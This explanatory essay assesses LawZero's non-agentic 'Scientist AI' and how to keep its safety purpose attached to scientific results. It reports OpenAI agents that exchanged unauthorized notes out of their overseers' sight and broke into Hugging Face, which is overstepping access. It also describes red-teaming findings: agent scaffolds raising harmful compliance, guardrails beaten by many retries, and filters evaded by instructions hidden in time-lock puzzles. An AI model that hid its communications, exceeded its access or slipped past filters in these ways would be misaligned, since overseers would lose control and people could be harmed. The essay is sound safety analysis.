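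Such a system may also find the predictor's mistakes. If Boltz-2 overrates a certain kind of molecule, the generator will produce more of that kind. The consequences could be worse with a guardrail. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. It would almost certainly stop an agent that proposed a single harmful plan, but an agent that tried 5,000 variations would get about five approved, if the guardrail's errors were independent.

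*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that safety can change when developers put a model inside an agent. The researchers ran each of four OpenAI language models alone and inside five agent systems for chemistry and biology, which add instructions, scientific tools and repeated steps but leave the model unchanged. They made 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as asking for a change that would make a compound more toxic, and counted a request as successful if at least one of three attempts produced harmful help.

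On its own, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with 2% of the requests. The table shows how the same model responded inside each agent system when the researchers asked without trying to trick it.

| GPT-5.2 | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Alone | 2% |
| With STELLA | 2% |
| With CACTUS | 4% |
| With ChemToolAgent | 20% |
| With Biomni | 24% |
| With DrugAgent | 72% |

Newer models did better. GPT-6-Luna was no more likely to comply with direct requests inside any of the five systems than alone. But an attacker who kept rewording a request in response to the model's answers succeeded with 2% of requests when the model was alone, and with 8% to 30% when it was inside an agent system. In some combinations of model and agent system, the system made the model safer. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of these systems cause the change.

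The study applies to non-agentic AI only by analogy. It tested general language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests, whereas a protein model usually has no learned refusals to lose. It also measured misuse by people, not hidden goals. Its lesson for non-agentic AI is that developers cannot infer that a whole system is safe from the safety of one part.

LawZero's safety case also does not cover agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the effects of several interacting predictors to future work. A customer could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent is safe because a laboratory truthfully described one of its components as non-agentic.

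### Does the safety label matter?

A tool can still reduce danger even if its users don't know why its makers built it. A refrigerator without CFCs protects the ozone layer whether or not its owner has heard of ozone. Likewise, if a laboratory buys a predictor instead of an agent because the predictor is cheaper, one fewer agent is in use.

Ought argued that developers find it easier to train AI on tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people or designing toxic molecules, than on questions about policy or the distant future. A tool that helps hundreds of thousands of people weigh evidence could partly correct this imbalance, even if most of them use it only for literature reviews.

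Commercial use might also pay for safety. In a forum comment (*All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*), Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, discussed Bengio's idea of a non-agentic system that could estimate the harm from an AI's actions. He called such a system a potential windfall because, if it worked, it would probably have other profitable uses.

The value of the first benefit depends on whether people use the tool instead of agents or inside them. If 300 laboratories replaced an agent with a LawZero model and 100 bought an agent because the model had made agents good enough, laboratories would use 200 fewer agents. If those figures were reversed, they would use 200 more. The growing use of specialized models on agent platforms and Elicit's addition of an agent suggest that people are at least as likely to use the tool inside agents as instead of them.

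The comparison with refrigerators also fails in an important way, because an owner cannot easily put CFCs back into a refrigerator designed to run without them, but a programmer can put a predictor into a loop in an afternoon. People who know why the model lacks agency have a reason not to do this, or at least to keep a person in the loop, while those who know only that the model is accurate have no such reason.

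The reply is most convincing for tools that agents cannot easily use to cause harm, such as those that forecast the weather or check the quality of medical trials. These tools would be worth having even if nobody connected them with AI safety. But weather services and drug companies already have reasons to pay for them, whereas few customers have a commercial reason to fund research on whether a predictor could have hidden goals.

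## How could an organization keep safety attached to its results?

An organization can start protecting its safety purpose before it trains a model, by choosing a scientific problem where the safety features change the answers. If users see no difference, as with the toxicologist's liver model, they have no reason to care whether a later version keeps those features. The organization can then write protections into its grants, licences and charter. It can also seek support in other ways, such as by building a guardrail.

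### Choosing the field

Public-health forecasting would suit Scientist AI better than protein structure prediction, because people react to forecasts, while a protein folds the same way whatever anyone predicts. Suppose a health ministry uses a model to forecast the chance of an antibiotic shortage and publishes the result. If the forecast is 20%, hospitals order normally and a shortage follows 20% of the time. If it is 99%, hospitals stockpile, which raises the chance of a shortage to 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

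Rewarding the model for its accuracy after release would favour the harmful forecast. A common measure of error is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This error averages 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. Consequence invariance removes this reward. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to the scaffold, which engineers could program to prefer the less harmful one.

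A field full of unreliable claims, such as research on whether a disputed treatment works, would also be suitable. Contextualization should make a model harder to mislead there. LawZero could test this by adding false papers to the training data of its own model and an ordinary one, then comparing how much their answers changed.

But success in such fields is harder to measure. Nobody can observe what hospitals would have done after a different forecast, so LawZero might have to start with simulated hospitals. Good results in a simulation would impress specialists less than winning a contest like CASP.

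### Saying in advance what success would show

Before training a model, LawZero could publish the claim the project tests, the comparison that will decide it and the result that would count against it. For the antibiotic model, it could say that matching an ordinary model's accuracy would suggest a low safety tax in this field, and that causing fewer false alarms would support consequence invariance. It could add that neither result would rule out hidden goals. Funders and journalists could then check the press release against this statement.

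The safety case offers a partial model in its plan for a search that could refute the claim that dangerous estimators are rare. Researchers would create many trained and untrained estimators and group them by their scores on the training objective. They would then look for dangerous ones, especially in the groups with scores that training tends to reach.

If researchers tested 1,000 randomly chosen estimators from a group and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the dangerous share of the group was below about 0.3%. To be equally confident that the share was below one in a billion, they would need to test about three billion and find none dangerous.

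LawZero also needs to explain the name of its system. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha of ARIA use "AI Scientists" for systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. Those systems are agents, while LawZero's "Scientist AI" is meant to be non-agentic. The names are easy to confuse, and SiliconANGLE (2025) called LawZero's system "AI Scientist" when it reported the launch. A careless announcement of a LawZero success could therefore promote agents.

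### Reserving a share of the money

Unrestricted money is the simplest protection, because LawZero could move it from a scientific project to safety research without asking anyone. A funder who wants a cure may refuse those terms but might still agree to reserve a fixed share of each grant for safety. The Human Genome Project shows how such an arrangement can work over decades.

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA from 1990 to 2003. James Watson, who had helped discover DNA's structure, led the part run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In October 1988 he announced that the project would spend some of its budget on studying its effects on society. People feared that insurers and employers would misuse genetic information, and remembered the forced sterilizations that eugenics had inspired. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*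 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH's genome centre reserved 3% of its budget for this research at first, and 5% from 1991. The Department of Energy, the other main American agency involved, reserved 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre to spend at least 5%.

Because the reserve was a percentage of the research budget, it grew as the budget grew. The centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), spent US$1.57 million on this research in 1990. In 2023 it spent US$23.53 million, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). Other countries adopted the idea. In 2001, the Dutch government earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics budget for similar work.

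The money created a field of research where almost no literature had existed. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) counts more than 600 projects over 35 years. Dolan and colleagues credit this research with helping to produce the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American health insurers and employers use genetic information. The research also contributed to the evidence in the Supreme Court case that Myriad Genetics lost over gene patents, and improved consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data.

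The programme had much less influence over the genome research itself. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". In early 1996 his successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the programme's working group, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had limits. The remaining members resigned after an outside review, and later advisory groups concentrated on grants and research priorities.

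The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that the programme studied the consequences of genetics when it should have done more to steer the research. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports his criticism and proposes setting aside 5% of the funding for research on deliberately altering the climate to pay for independent studies.

LawZero could learn from this that a reserve can support researchers for decades without giving them any say in what their colleagues build. It would need to give control of the money to someone who does not run the scientific project, and let that person delay a release. It should also write the reserve into the grant contract, because the programme that Congress protected still exists, while the Department of Energy eventually closed its smaller one. Legal protection still has limits, as NHGRI has lost its communications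 staff and cannot update its website, which makes it harder to reach the researchers it funds. But in May 2026 it proposed to renew the protected programme's grants, in *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026).

A 5% share would be too small if LawZero paid for the scientific project itself. In the earlier break-even example, the safety programme needed 53% of the new money to recover its costs, or about US$32 million of the US$60 million that a success would bring in, while a 5% share would provide only US$3 million. A 5% share would make more sense if a funder covered the whole cost of the science and paid for safety research on top.

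### Releasing the model

Before releasing a model, LawZero could compare how much work scientists do with it to how much an agent does with and without it. If the agent gained far more than the scientists, an open release would mainly strengthen agents. Publishing the comparison would also help lawmakers estimate what would be lost by restricting agents in that field.

LawZero could then use a licence to forbid customers from running the model in a loop without human approval. It would have trouble enforcing this, because a customer's computers are private and lawsuits are expensive. Many programmers also avoid software with such restrictions, since the usual definition of open source doesn't allow limits on what people use a program for.

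A licence for code and trained models also does not stop competitors from building their own version of a published method. Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, limited it to non-commercial use and banned training similar models on its predictions. By November, MIT researchers had released Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2, with comparable accuracy and a licence that allows commercial use. A LawZero licence might likewise delay copying by only a few months.

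LawZero would have more control if it kept the model on its own computers and sold access. It could notice a customer sending thousands of queries overnight and ask who was approving the experiments. But it would have to pay for the computing, and drug companies might refuse to send it their confidential molecules.

### What a charter can and cannot prevent

As a non-profit, LawZero has no shareholders who could demand that it drop safety research to earn more. Its stated mission is to deliver "trustworthy, highly-capable, safe-by-design AI systems as a global public good". But a drug-discovery model could fit that description, so LawZero could spend years on one without departing from its mission. Donors could stop giving, but few outsiders could force it to change direction.

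An organization's board might intervene to keep safety attached to its results. LawZero (2026) announced in January that its new board and advisory council would safeguard the mission. They include Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair, and Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister. The same people are supposed to guide fundraising and compute strategy, so they could face a difficult choice if a large grant for drug discovery included no money for safety.

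OpenAI shows how much a non-profit can change once it needs investors. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and later raised money through a company that the non-profit controlled. When it proposed to restructure, critics published an open letter listing the safeguards at stake, including a cap on investors' profits and a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI. Not For Private Gain argued that even OpenAI's revised plan did not adequately protect its legal duty to put the charitable mission first. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, which removed the profit cap but let the non-profit keep the power to appoint the company's directors.

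Fried and Reiter (2026) see a built-in conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Both companies raise money from investors who want profits, then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up for the mission. LawZero avoids this conflict as long as it has no investors. It would face a similar conflict if it set up a company to sell a successful scientific model, as Ought did with Elicit.

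A more specific charter could require a two-thirds board vote before LawZero sells its inventions, reserve a share of compute for safety research, and make LawZero publish how it divides its staff. The vote would make a sudden sale difficult. Gradual neglect of safety research is harder to prevent, because managers could meet a compute quota with safety studies that never affect a product.

### Would a guardrail be a better way to win support?

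A company that buys a guardrail is paying for safety, so success with that product would be less likely to draw LawZero's work away from its purpose. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

LawZero's product will have to compete with much simpler tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested agents with and without fixed rules that software enforces. In 20% to 78% of task runs without the rules, the agents broke requirements that such rules could cover. The rules prevented all of these violations without making the agents less useful. A rule that an agent may cancel only its own user's bookings would have stopped the gym-class agent without Scientist AI. The product would have to catch harms that are difficult to put into a rule, such as a software patch that unexpectedly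 shuts down a hospital system.

Guardrails based on prediction have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested models that predicted whether an agent's proposed action would lead to a risky situation. Giving these predictions more influence did not consistently make the agents safer, and the benefit varied between models and environments. The strictest use of predictions could reduce how many tasks agents completed and cost much more to run. The study did not test Scientist AI, so LawZero could still do better, and it could use the same tests to show this.

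### Can one model reliably filter another?

Guardrails also have mathematical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some AI models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can recognize every harmful request. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to solve.

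One such puzzle asks the recipient to square a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, the product of two prime numbers. If *N* is 77, squaring 2 ten times in this way gives 16. The recipient has to do every step, but a sender who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut:

- Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024.
- Because 2 to the power 60 leaves a remainder of 1, where 60 is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), the sender can subtract 60 from the power as often as possible. That leaves 4.
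- 2 to the power 4 is 16.

Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long, whose factors nobody else can find in a reasonable time.

An attacker can put a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking request. The AI model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a faster filter does not have time to solve it and so cannot distinguish the request from a harmless one. Another theorem shows that a filter that checks a model's answers can be unable to distinguish some harmful answers from safe ones, even if it uses more computation than the model. Both results depend on standard assumptions in cryptography about which calculations are hard.

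Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. Bengio's group accepts that a guardrail must be as capable as the agent it checks, but Ball's group asks why anyone with such a guardrail would still use the untrusted agent. They add that taking an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is, which would be a problem for a system that isn't supposed to act.

Bengio's group could reply that the theorems show only that such models can exist. The theorems don't estimate how often a real agent would behave this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in the proofs are contrived. But they warn that attackers have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before, as in 2016, when a thief used one to steal more than US$60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

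LawZero could also program the guardrail to withhold approval when it is unsure. That alone would not solve the problem, because a filter that can't tell two requests apart must block the harmless one as often as the harmful one. But the proof applies only if harmless requests are varied enough to hide a puzzle. If a laboratory let users choose from only 20 standard instructions for its agent, each instruction could carry at most about 4.3 bits of hidden information, and an attacker would need more than 470 of them to hide a 2,048-bit number. The restriction would make the agent safer but less flexible.

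Lu and Bengio offer another partial answer by treating Scientist AI as one safeguard among several. In their design, separate software limits the agent's permissions, and a monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel that the agent cannot alter. Even if the agent decoded a hidden order to steal data, it would still need access to the data.

The best reply may be to rely less on outside filters. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside a model, which Bengio's later plan for an agent based on an honest predictor tries to achieve. Their results are therefore a more serious problem for the guardrail than for that agent. But LawZero has not shown that the agent would resist such attacks either, because the safety case leaves malicious queries to future work.

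### Comparing the ways to win support

Theoretical arguments need little besides researchers' time, and nobody is likely to mistake a theorem about dangerous estimators for ordinary AI-for-science work. But few officials or donors can judge such a theorem themselves. Bengio's reputation persuades a much wider audience and was available from the start, although it depends on one person.

In the table, the times are rough estimates, except for LawZero's own target for the guardrail.

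| Route | Cost | Time | What it proves | Who responds | How easily the safety purpose is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific result | Thousands to millions of US dollars for training, plus staff and data | One to three years | The model predicts well in one field | Scientists, health funders and science agencies | Easily, because the result is useful without it |
| Working guardrail | High, with extra computing for every check | First products due in 2027 | The guardrail blocks certain harms under test | Companies that use agents, insurers and regulators | Less easily, though buyers may use it to justify riskier agents |
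| Theoretical safety argument | Mostly salaries | Months to years | The design is safe if the assumptions hold | Safety researchers and specialist donors | With difficulty, because it has few other uses |
| Founder's standing | Little new money, after decades of research | Immediate | Nothing about the design | Ministers, donors, journalists and recruits | With difficulty while the founder leads, more easily afterwards |

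The routes can support one another, as when Bengio's reputation helped pay for work on the guardrail and the safety case.

### The cost of delay

At LawZero's launch, Bengio told Axios that US$30 million would last about 18 months, SiliconANGLE reported. A two-year scientific project started then would have outlasted the money by about six months. The Canadian and German commitment has eased that problem, but LawZero still has a limited number of researchers.

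Suppose the guardrail needs 60 person-years of work. A staff of 40 could finish it in 18 months. If ten of them worked on biology instead, the other 30 would need two years, which is six months longer. With a staff of 100, moving ten people would delay the guardrail by less than a month. These estimates are right only if twice as many people work twice as fast, which is rarely true in research.

Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another during security tests. Lu and Bengio report that an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized communication late that month but did not recognize its significance. By the time security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on July 19, the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A guardrail that arrives late misses such incidents, and then has to work on more capable agents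 than its developers had planned for.

The delay would be shorter if the scientific project produced software that the guardrail also needed, such as a working version of contextualization. If half of the ten biologists' and engineers' work could also be used for the guardrail, the guardrail in the example would be less than three months late instead of six. LawZero could limit the delay further by deciding in advance to end the project on a set date unless the model had beaten its control.
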